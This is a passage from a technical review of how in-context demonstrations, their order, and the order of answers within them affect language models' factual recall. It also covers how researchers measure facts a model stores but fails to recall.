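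The effect was consistent only in Pythia models with more than a billion parameters. The same 128 tokens lowered the share of false answers by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. In those two models, the passage may have weakened the influence of the false statement, so that they gave the stored answer instead. Fouilhé and colleagues did not establish why the passage had the opposite effect in Pythia.

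## The order of demonstrations and of the answers in them

A language model processes a prompt from left to right, so its hidden states for one demonstration can draw on earlier demonstrations but not on later ones. If the ambiguous pair "Kant → Königsberg" follows "Mozart → Salzburg", it comes after a pair that fits only place of birth. If the Kant pair comes first, nothing before it indicates which relation is meant. The last position can attend to both pairs in either order, but the pairs' hidden states differ between the two orders. Distance from the question may matter too, since later country-capital pairs received more attention in the function-vector experiments of Wang and colleagues.

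A set of *k* demonstrations has *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. That makes 24 orders for four demonstrations, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten, so researchers can test every order only for very small sets.

### Recency and majority-label bias

The first evidence that order matters came mainly from classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, and had it label further reviews. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the four. With only two demonstrations, reversing them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

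They traced much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is the tendency to give the answer that occurs most often in the demonstrations, and recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

Both biases also appeared on LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test of facts. After four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. The excess was largest for the later demonstrations:

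| Demonstration | Model repeats its answer | Its answer is correct | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 points |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 points |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 points |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 points |

(The rates add up to more than 50.2%, presumably because several demonstrations can have the same answer.) These figures do not show how often the model repeated an answer in place of a fact it had stored. A model that has not stored someone's birthplace has to guess, and a city from the prompt is a reasonable guess.

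Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction. They replaced the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A", measured how probable each answer still was, and divided by that probability:

corrected score = P(answer | demonstrations, question) / P(answer | demonstrations, "N/A")

With one prompt, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.618 and "negative" 0.382 when the input was "N/A". Suppose that for a real review it gives "positive" 0.55 and "negative" 0.45. Dividing each by its "N/A" probability gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, so the label changes to negative. For open answers, subtracting the "N/A" probability worked better than dividing by it.

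On LAMA, the correction raised the same model's accuracy from 14.0% to 22.7% without demonstrations, when the model is mainly biased towards common words such as "America". It raised accuracy from 35.8% to 37.4% with four demonstrations and left it at 42.5% with eight. A general bias towards certain answers therefore explains few of the errors that remain after eight demonstrations.

### Good orders do not transfer between models

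Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Accuracy varied less in larger models on this task, but on another classification task it still depended on the order in models with billions of parameters.

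One order of the demonstrations gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% in the next largest. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and the largest GPT-3 model was 0.05, so the ranking for one model barely predicted the ranking for the other.

Most of the bad orders led a model to give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without labelled test data. They had the model generate artificial inputs, recorded the share *p* of inputs that received each label, and preferred orders with a high entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by a relative 13% over eleven classification tasks.

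The method does not apply to factual questions, which have no short list of labels to balance. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that most scores for ranking demonstration orders require a finite set of labels and are undefined for open-ended answers. This may be one reason research on order has concentrated on classification.

### Attention heads that counteract recency

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) identifies part of the mechanism behind recency bias. Gao and Gao tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 attention heads copy labels from demonstrations that resemble the new sentence, and they favour later demonstrations. Another 24 heads lower the score of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao switched off those 24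 heads, the model preferred whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Reordering the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but it changed the margin by more than 1 in half of the prompts, enough to multiply or divide the odds of the correct label by at least 2.7. An average score can hide large effects of order on individual questions.

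The labels in these prompts had no meaning outside the prompt. In factual recall, the copied answer competes with a stored one. Order may matter less when the stored fact is strong, but Gao and Gao did not test this.

### Reordering a set or replacing it

Researchers have studied the choice of demonstrations more than their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two effects directly in *Order Matters*. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and sorted each set by a fixed rule, mostly alphabetical, so that orders would be comparable across sets. They then tested every set in the same ten rearrangements.

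The result is a grid of 100 accuracies, with one row per set and one column per order:

order sensitivity = average standard deviation within a row

selection sensitivity = average standard deviation within a column

The experiments used 15 models, made up of GPT-5-nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt held 8 to 28 demonstrations, and each accuracy was measured on 500 test questions. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when the order of the demonstrations changed and 2.25 when the selection changed. Selection had about a 9% larger effect than order in the classification tasks, and a 46% larger effect in the mathematics tasks, where the model had to write out an answer.

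None of the tasks tests only factual recall. Four involve sorting news articles or encyclopedia entries into categories, and two are mathematics tests. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, comes closest, but many of its questions require reasoning, and the correct answer is always among the options. Li and colleagues report that the standard deviation on MMLU averaged 1.72 points across models when the order of demonstrations changed and 2.06 when the selection changed. Gemma 3 27B raises both averages. Its standard deviation for order was 5.3 points, compared with 0.7–1.9 points in the other 14 models.

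Chance could explain part of these smaller figures. Even if no order were better than another, accuracy would vary between orders if the model answered some questions correctly half the time. With 50 such questions out of 500, the standard deviation would be √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500, or about 0.7 percentage points.

The evidence that some orders really are better is stronger if an order chosen on one group of questions also works on another. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on 1,000 questions, picked the best one and tested it on new questions. On encyclopedia entries, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the five models tested gained only 0 to 2.2 points. An order chosen on one of the two mathematics tests did no better than average on the other.

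The averages for order and selection are similar when sets of demonstrations are drawn at random. An experiment on closed-book questions shows that choosing demonstrations deliberately can have a much larger effect.

### Order and single-answer factual questions

The most direct test is a small experiment by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* For each question in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they chose the 64 most similar training questions as demonstrations. They then varied only the order:

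| Order of the 64 demonstrations | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Most similar first | 41.6% |
| Three random orders | 42.0%, 42.5%, 42.0% |
| Most similar last | 42.8% |

The scores differ by at most 1.2 points, and a score near 42% on about 3,600 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points. On two other sets of factual questions, putting the most similar demonstration first did slightly better than putting it last. Selecting the demonstrations made a larger difference of about 13 points, since 64 random ones scored 28.6% on the 3,600 questions. Not all of that gain is better recall, because similar demonstrations sometimes contain the answer. For a question about which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens in Delhi, one demonstration was nearly the same question, with the answer "the Persian style of architecture".

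Zhao and colleagues' LAMA results also suggest a modest effect on accuracy. They tested five random sets of demonstrations, each in an arbitrary order, so their figures combine the effects of selection and order. With four demonstrations, the standard deviation on LAMA was 3.8 points for the smaller GPT-3 and 2.4 for the largest. The smaller model's standard deviation on film reviews was 10.2 points. However, LAMA scores are averages over many relations, which may hide larger swings in some of them.

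Kumar and Talukdar (2021), in *Reordering Examples Helps during Priming-based Few-Shot Learning*, searched for good orders of factual demonstrations. They gave BERT ten facts about the same relation before each LAMA blank, and a program repeatedly recombined the best orders found so far. Accuracy over 41 relations was 40.3%, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written templates without demonstrations. This comparison does not separate the benefit of a good order from that of having demonstrations at all. BERT also reads in both directions, so the left-to-right explanation does not apply to it.

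This evidence is thin because it comes from models released by 2020, and only Liu and colleagues reordered a fixed set of demonstrations and reported the accuracy. They tried five orders but did not report how many individual answers changed. Their scores could have stayed near 42% while the model recalled different facts under different orders. The constant average margin in Gao and Gao's experiment shows that this is possible. If a model recalls a fact under one order and misses it under another, the miss is a recall failure, even if the overall score does not change.

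Studies from 2025 and 2026 in other settings found that the effect of order depends heavily on the task. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), reordering the demonstrations for two Gemini models changed the outcome for 0–0.5% of school mathematics problems but 32–54% of programming problems. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that as demonstrations were added, order mattered less on tasks that need no reasoning, but more when the demonstrations were worked solutions to reasoning problems. Recency bias also persists in some newer models; *SMMILE* (2025) found it in models that answer questions about medical images.

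Moving the whole block of demonstrations can also change a model's answers. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with five demonstrations in a fixed order, placing the block in different parts of the prompt. On question-answering tasks, placing the block after the question instead of before it changed over 30% of the answers without improving accuracy. On MMLU, larger models were generally less affected.

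### The order of answers within a demonstration

When a question has several correct answers, each demonstration lists them in some order. In one demonstration, for example, the answers to who chairs the US Federal Reserve were Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who held the post at different times. In the same study that compared known and unknown demonstrations, Lee and colleagues tested whether this order affects the answers a model gives. They used the five most similar questions as demonstrations and changed only the order of the answers.

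One method ranks the answers by perplexity, from lowest to highest, so that those most familiar to the model come first. Lee and colleagues computed each answer's perplexity when it came after the question and five similar demonstrations. If "Alan Greenspan" has a perplexity of 1.7 and "Janet Yellen" has one of 3.3, Greenspan comes first.

The other method is constrained decoding. The model writes the list itself, but at each step the software allows only tokens that continue one of the remaining correct answers, and the model takes the most likely one. The software removes each completed answer from the options, but the answer stays in the model's context. Each choice therefore depends on the answers already listed, whereas perplexity scores each answer separately.

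Lee and colleagues also tried both rankings in reverse, alphabetical order and random order. They first checked whether Llama 2 13B copied the order it had seen, by counting how many neighbouring pairs of answers in its output followed that order. For comparison, they made the same count after demonstrations with randomly ordered answers. These are averages over five test sets:

| Order in the demonstrations | Output pairs in this order | Same count after random order |
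|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 93.7% | 55.1% |
| Best-known first, by constrained decoding | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Best-known first, by perplexity | 60.2% | 55.9% |
| Least-known first, by perplexity | 45.5% | 44.1% |
| Least-known first, by constrained decoding | 43.5% | 42.2% |

The model copied alphabetical order almost perfectly but barely copied the least-known-first orders. After seeing those orders, it still put the better-known answer first in more than half of the pairs. It also did this after demonstrations with randomly ordered answers, so listing familiar answers first seems to be its default.

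Alphabetical order led the model to give about 1.5 more answers per question than random order, but many of the extra answers were wrong. On the QAMPARI test questions, recall (here, the share of the correct answers that the model gives) rose from 10.9% to 11.8%, while precision fell from 25.2% to 23.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model gives more answers when the order is easy to learn.

The effect on F1 was small:

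| Order in the demonstrations | AmbigQA | QAMPARI | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Alphabetical | 20.3 | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| Best-known first, by perplexity | 20.5 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| Best-known first, by constrained decoding | 20.5 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Least-known first, by perplexity | 20.2 | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| Least-known first, by constrained decoding | 20.1 | 12.4 | 18.8 |

Putting the best-known answers first gave the highest scores on all three datasets. The gains over random order were statistically significant on QAMPARI and QUEST but not on AmbigQA, where questions have only two or three answers to arrange. On QUEST, recall rose from 19.7% to 20.8% and precision stayed at 24.8%, so the model recalled slightly more facts and the share of its answers that were wrong did not rise.

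The gain disappeared when Lee and colleagues used random demonstrations instead of similar ones. With random demonstrations, F1 on QUEST was 3.5 when the answers were randomly ordered and 3.4 when the best-known came first. Alphabetical order still produced more answers, 6.0 per question instead of 3.4, but F1 fell to 3.0. Replacing similar demonstrations with random ones lowered F1 by about 16 points, far more than any change in the order of the answers, although some of the similar questions may have shared answers with the test question.

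The benefit also depends on the model. For OPT 13B, which stored fewer of the facts, putting the best-known answers first helped on QUEST but had no consistent effect on the other two datasets. GPT-3.5 gained 0.7 points on QUEST and 0.1 on QAMPARI when Lee and colleagues ordered the answers by Llama 2's perplexity. The facts most familiar to Llama 2 may not be the ones most familiar to GPT-3.5, which could explain the smaller gains.

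## When true demonstrations reduce the use of stored knowledge

Demonstrations that are true, clearly formatted and about the same kind of problem as the question can still lead a model to rely less on its stored knowledge. Jang, Park and colleagues found this with science problems that require a textbook law (*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, 2026). When they added ten demonstrations generated by the same law, GPT-5.2 derived fewer answers from the law and estimated more from the numbers in the demonstrations.

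### Sixty problems that require a remembered law

The benchmark has 12 tasks in each of five fields: economics, chemistry, physics, biology and geoscience. In each task, the model has to recall a law, use the measurements in the problem to infer hidden quantities, and then compute the answer from them. One physics task gives temperature readings from a cooling object. The model must recall Newton's law of cooling, work out the room temperature and the cooling rate, and calculate when the object will reach 30 °C.

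Jang, Park and colleagues generated 50 problems per task, choosing the hidden quantities at random. They generated the ten demonstrations the same way. Each demonstration showed a set of measurements and the final number, with no formula or working. GPT-5.2 attempted 3,000 problems zero-shot and 3,000 with demonstrations, with instructions to reason step by step in both conditions.

GPT-4o then sorted the answers into three groups by their written reasoning. An answer was law-derived if the reasoning used a named equation and algebra, fitted if it extrapolated from numerical patterns, and mixed if it used a formula but took some values from the demonstrations.

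| Field | Accuracy, zero-shot → ten demonstrations | Law-derived answers, zero-shot → ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% → 72.7% | 100.0% → 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% → 59.8% | 91.8% → 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% → 85.2% | 99.8% → 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% → 72.5% | 87.8% → 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% → 68.7% | 85.7% → 65.7% |
| All | 73.2% → 71.8% | 93.0% → 79.2% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, because the loss in economics and the gain in geoscience nearly cancelled out. The share of law-derived answers fell in every field, by 6 to 20 percentage points. But about four fifths of the answers still came from the law after ten demonstrations, so "suppress" in the paper's title is a strong word for this effect.

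The changes in accuracy also varied within fields. In chemistry, accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on a task about the Nernst equation but rose from 12% to 78% on one about the Tafel equation. When Jang, Park and colleagues allowed for such differences between tasks, the changes in economics and geoscience remained statistically significant, but the change in chemistry did not.

Three other models showed the same pattern in the two extreme fields. In economics, ten demonstrations lowered accuracy from 100.0% to 93.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 81.4% to 71.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 78.1% to 71.7% for DeepSeek V3. In geoscience, accuracy rose by 10.0 to 18.3 points for all three. These results replicate only the changes in accuracy, because the strategy labels cover only GPT-5.2.

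### The Cournot example

One economics task concerns a Cournot market, in which two firms each choose how much to produce. The price falls as their total output *Q* rises, according to P = a − bQ, and each unit costs *c* to make. The task is to find the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

Without demonstrations, GPT-5.2 derived the answer from the theory. The results it gave imply that *b* is 0.667 and a − c is 66.7, so the steps are as follows (with rounded figures):

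output of each firm = (a − c) / 3b = 33.3

total output Q = 2 × 33.3 = 66.7

a − P = bQ = 44.4

consumer surplus = ½ × (a − P) × Q = 1,481.5

With ten demonstrations, GPT-5.2 still derived the output of 66.7 from the theory. It then looked for demonstrations with a similar output and found one with 60, where the surplus was 1,216.5, and one with 70, where it was 1,706.5. Since 66.7 is about 0.67 of the way from 60 to 70, it estimated:

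consumer surplus ≈ 1,216.5 + 0.67 × (1,706.5 − 1,216.5) = 1,544.8

This is about 4% too high. The surplus equals ½bQ², so it depends on the slope *b* as well as output, and the demonstrations describe markets with different slopes. If the outputs of 60 and 70 are exact, the slopes are about 0.68 and 0.70, and this difference causes most of the error. The rest comes from drawing a straight line between two points on a curve. On this task, accuracy fell from 100% to 74%.

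### A gain from the same shift

A geoscience task asks how long a particle will take to sink after a "depth shift". Without demonstrations, GPT-5.2 correctly assumed a constant speed but subtracted the shift from the depth, which gave 66.6. With demonstrations, it noticed that the answers grew with the added depth and multiplied the original time by the ratio of the new depth to the old one:

132.18 × 1.496 = 197.7

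This is the correct answer, and accuracy on the task rose from 26% to 100%. Jang, Park and colleagues classify the second answer as fitted and say it uses no physics. But a particle sinking at constant speed takes time proportional to the depth, so the fitted rule is equivalent to the law. The demonstrations mainly showed that the shift was an increase, which the question had apparently left unclear. Much of the gain therefore resembles what comes from clarifying a relation in factual questions.

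Jang, Park and colleagues explain the opposite results in economics and geoscience by comparing the accuracy of each method. Overall accuracy is the sum, over the three methods, of the share of answers that use a method multiplied by its accuracy. For economics with ten demonstrations (law-derived, mixed and fitted, in that order), this gives:

0.803 × 78.2% + 0.177 × 50.9% + 0.020 × 41.7% = 72.7%

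Without demonstrations, every economics answer was law-derived and 88.3% were correct, so moving to the other methods lowered accuracy. In geoscience, only 54.1% of the law-derived answers were correct without demonstrations, so the same move could not lower accuracy as much.

This explanation is incomplete because the accuracy of the law-derived answers also changed. If that accuracy had stayed at 88.3% in economics, the overall score would have been 80.8%, so about half of the loss occurred among answers that still followed the law. In geoscience, it rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. If it had stayed at 54.1%, the overall score would have risen by about 2 points instead of 13. These are rough estimates, since the problems on which GPT-5.2 changed its method may have been easier or harder than the others.

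A second classification separately recorded whether each answer used the correct law and had the correct numbers. With demonstrations, the share of geoscience answers with the right law but wrong numbers fell from 44% to 20%, while the share with the wrong law but right numbers rose from 10% to 21%. The demonstrations thus corrected many numerical errors, but GPT-5.2 used the correct law less often.

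### Doubts about the labels and the prompts

Two people labelled 100 samples of reasoning by strategy, and GPT-4o matched their agreed labels on 96. However, Jang, Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. GPT-5.2 could recall a law without writing it down, or write down a law and get the number in another way.

The labels also cover more than the use of demonstrations. GPT-4o labelled 189 of the 3,000 zero-shot answers as fitted, although those prompts contained no demonstrations. GPT-5.2 presumably extrapolated these answers from the measurements in the problem.

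Another difficulty is that the two prompts end differently. The zero-shot prompt ends with "Solve step by step", while the few-shot prompt ends with "Answer=", which may lead the model to answer more quickly even though both prompts include an instruction to show reasoning. Earlier experiments found that the words just before an answer can strongly affect recall.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the layout of the prompt, and the results with one demonstration make this a serious concern. In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3% with no demonstrations to 76.4% with one, which is about three quarters of the loss after ten. It was 74.7% with five and 74.2% with twenty. A model can't interpolate between demonstrations when it has only one, although it could still scale the demonstrated answer up or down. Ending the zero-shot prompt with "Answer=" would test whether the layout contributes.

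In geoscience, one demonstration raised accuracy from 55.3% to 65.8%. This is consistent with the demonstrations clarifying the question, since a single one can show whether a shift is an increase.

### Worked solutions, hints and probabilities

Bare pairs of measurements and answers may encourage fitting because they give the model nothing else to follow, so Jang, Park and colleagues tested demonstrations with complete derivations. When the derivations solved the same task as the question, GPT-5.2 scored 98.6–99.7% in every field. True demonstrations of the same law can be very helpful if they include the working, although the model may only be copying the procedure.

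To prevent such copying, Jang, Park and colleagues also used worked solutions to other tasks in the same field. Accuracy in economics was 77.5%, better than with bare pairs but still well below the zero-shot score. Accuracy in chemistry also partly recovered, to 62.2%. They measured only accuracy in this control, so it does not show whether GPT-5.2 used the law less often. They also changed the tasks in the demonstrations when they added the working, and a solution to a different problem could mislead the model for other reasons.

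Naming the correct equation next to the ten bare pairs did not help in economics, where accuracy was 67.9%. This suggests that the difficulty there was not just failing to remember which law applied. In biology, the same hint lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 48.3%, a drop that displaced knowledge does not readily explain. Having GPT-5.2 state the equation before it saw the demonstrations worked better in both fields, but accuracy in economics still reached only 75.4%.

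Accuracy also depends on how a problem is worded. When Jang, Park and colleagues replaced the scientific terms with invented words, zero-shot accuracy fell to between 2.5% and 13.8%, depending on the field. With ten demonstrations, it was between 21.7% and 40.0%. They conclude that the model recalls a law by recognising familiar terms. But without those terms, a problem may no longer specify which law applies, so a human expert might fail too.

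The best evidence that does not depend on strategy labels comes from token probabilities in three smaller models. For each of 300 problems, Jang, Park and colleagues calculated a fitted answer by applying ordinary least squares to the ten demonstrations. They then measured how the demonstrations changed the probability of this answer and of the correct one:

change = log P(answer | ten demonstrations) − log P(answer | zero-shot)

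| Model | Fitted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.37 | −1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.82 | −1.39 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.77 | −0.89 |

With natural logarithms, the change for Llama means the fitted answer became about 17 times as likely and the correct answer about a quarter as likely. If the demonstrations had only shown that the answer should be a number, both should have become more likely. The result supports a shift towards fitting, but it does not show that GPT-5.2 behaves the same way. The changes also do not show how likely either answer was to begin with.

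### From laws to names and dates

A law connects measurements to an answer, so a model without the law can still estimate the answer from similar cases. Names and dates are different. Grünberg's birth year, for example, cannot be calculated from those of Einstein and Heisenberg. A model might still use weak patterns, such as guessing a birthplace from the sound of a surname, but the benchmark does not test this.

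A model can, however, copy a name or date from a demonstration. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) define a copying error in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* as a wrong answer that matches one of the answers in the demonstrations. For example, a model makes a copying error if it says Marta Wellin was born in Hamburg after a true demonstration that Brahms was born there. If the model has stored her correct birthplace, Trieste, the error is also a recall failure.

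Ali and colleagues found that most of the errors three small models made on three word-form tasks, such as forming plurals, were copying errors. They then identified neurons that promoted copying in a separate vowel-counting task. Switching these neurons off improved results across a range of tasks. The study's tasks also included capitals and currencies, but the error analysis covered only word forms.

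On the factual questions in LAMA, Zhao and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-3 model repeated a demonstrated answer about twice as often as it should have. At least a quarter of all its answers were therefore wrong copies. These copies make up roughly two fifths of its errors, though some of them may not be recall failures.

Despite the copying, demonstrations greatly improved accuracy on LAMA:

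| Model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 14.0% | 29.7% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 23.5% | 48.9% | 62.0% | 63.8% |

In some classification tasks, copying from the demonstrations hurt accuracy more than the demonstrations helped it. When the smaller model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, one demonstration lowered its accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the category it had just seen.

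Newer models copy to very different degrees. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which the correct answer was a new form that the model had to construct, and compared the probability of that form with the probability of an answer the model could copy. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30%. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B constructed the right form. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of physics problems, also reports that in preliminary trials models sometimes repeated answers from the demonstrations. The test was then designed so that no correct answer matched one in the demonstrations and copying could not raise the score.

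A model that copies an answer from the prompt may still have its own answer stored. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, gave small models false statements about facts the models could recall. They then computed a vector from the difference between prompts with irrelevant and relevant statements, and added it to the hidden states at the false answer. In Gemma 2 2B, this restored up to 66% of the correct answers on one set of questions. A vector a tenth as strong was enough to induce copying, and it worked at more positions in the prompt. Because the statements were false and concerned the fact being asked about, the results may not carry over to true demonstrations about other facts.

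### Other cases where correct demonstrations lower accuracy

Correct demonstrations can also mislead a model by showing a method that is wrong for the question. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models correct, detailed solutions to problems similar to the one asked. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1–5 points with one demonstration and 4–8 with three.

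In one problem, no three neighbouring chairs could all be occupied. After a demonstration about adjacent pairs, the model wrongly ruled out occupying any two neighbouring chairs. Accuracy partly recovered when Wang, Liang and colleagues let the model use the demonstration while reasoning but removed it before the final answer, though it stayed lower than without demonstrations.

The result depends on the model and the demonstrations. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher on a mathematics test with six solutions from a stronger model as demonstrations than it did zero-shot.

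Correct demonstrations can also suggest a pattern that does not apply to the question. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the sentiment of film reviews, for example by replacing "I can say" that a film is wonderful with "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. Llama 3.1 8B classified 98.2% of ordinary reviews correctly with 32 original demonstrations, but only 66.0% with 32 edited ones. Replacing the reviews with unrelated factual sentences reduced accuracy much less. The edited reviews barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models.

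Direct evidence on factual questions is limited. *MHQA* (2025), a test of mental-health knowledge, reports that demonstrations with reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy by 2.1% but slightly lowered its accuracy on questions about single facts, while GPT-3.5 improved on those questions. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) also found mixed effects on medical exam questions. On FACT-BENCH, by contrast, GPT-4 gave more correct answers after ten true demonstrations about other relations.

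Even when demonstrations raise average accuracy, a model may recall some facts only without them. In *MHQA*, models answered some questions correctly zero-shot but incorrectly with demonstrations, and did the reverse on others. Counting both kinds of change would give a better estimate of how often true demonstrations interfere with recall. This would also require repeated runs with each prompt, because some answers change by chance.

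## Measuring facts that are stored but not recalled

A wrong answer is a recall failure only if the model stores the fact, so researchers need evidence of storage that does not depend on the answer. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model could complete the text they had taken the fact from. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Each method defines a stored fact differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

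### Completing the source text

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object that appears later in the article. In one example, the subject is the Scottish band Love and Money, and the object is Bobby Paterson, the bassist who formed it with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

Two prompts test whether the model has stored a fact. Both contain the article's text before the object, typically about 100 words. The first prompt stops just before Paterson's name, and the model has to continue the text. This closely resembles pretraining, but an instruction-tuned model may reasonably continue with something other than the name, so the second prompt replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist.

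Four questions test recall without the article's text. Two direct questions ask for the object (the bassist), and two reverse questions ask for the subject (the band). In each direction, one question keeps much of the article's wording and the other is phrased as a person might ask it.

Each model responded to every prompt eight times at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses. The score for a prompt leaves out responses that were only partly right or could not be judged:

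g = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A fact counts as stored if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage prompts. It counts as recalled if *g* is above 0.5 on all four questions. These are the results for some of the 13 models when they answered without reasoning first, as percentages of the facts tested:

| Model | Stored | Stored and recalled | Stored but not recalled | Share of stored facts recalled |
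|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored nearly all the facts in this benchmark, but GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of them and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. Missing knowledge explains few of their errors on it.

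Larger Gemma models store more facts and also recall a larger share of the facts they store, from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these models that a larger size increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve recall. The stored facts that a model fails to recall do grow with size, from 13.4% of all facts to 40.2%, but this is because larger models store more facts.

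### How the definitions affect the gap

The test for storage is much easier to pass than the test for recall, because one success out of two is enough for storage while recall requires four out of four. This would produce a gap even if all six prompts were equally difficult. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each prompt, and its successes are independent. Then:

stored: 1 − 0.08² = 99.4%

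recalled: 0.92⁴ = 71.6%

These figures are close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. In reality, a model that passes one prompt about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions alone would produce a smaller gap. Calderon and colleagues chose the two rules because they argue that one success shows a fact is available, whereas real knowledge of a fact should let a model give it however the question is asked.

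GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it stored, so on average it failed a single direct question for at most 17.1% of them. That is about half the failure rate under the stricter rule, which requires the model to pass all four questions. The stricter rule's figure of a third is therefore too high as an estimate of how often a user asking one ordinary question would meet a recall failure.

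The source text may also help a model guess the answer. If an article about the fictional composer Marta Wellin mentioned her father's job in a Trieste shipyard, a model could guess her birthplace without having stored it. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues had a model reject facts whose answers were trivial or easy to guess from the text. A model that is better at inference may still guess more of the remaining answers, so the storage figures for the strongest models could be somewhat too high. Repeating the test with articles about events after a model's training ended would show how often it guesses correctly.

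The storage test seems to miss few facts that the models can recall. In every model, at most 0.5% of the facts passed all four recall questions but neither storage prompt. This check cannot detect stored facts that none of the six prompts brings out.

### Rare facts

Language models answer questions about obscure subjects less accurately than questions about famous ones. Earlier studies usually attributed this to a lack of stored knowledge. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read fifth of articles with facts from the least-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

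Multiplying the storage rate by the recall rate for stored facts gives the share of all facts that Gemini 3 Pro stored and recalled, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model stored rare facts as reliably as popular ones, the 60% would rise by about 3 percentage points. If it instead recalled stored rare facts as reliably as stored popular ones, the 60% would rise by about 20 points.

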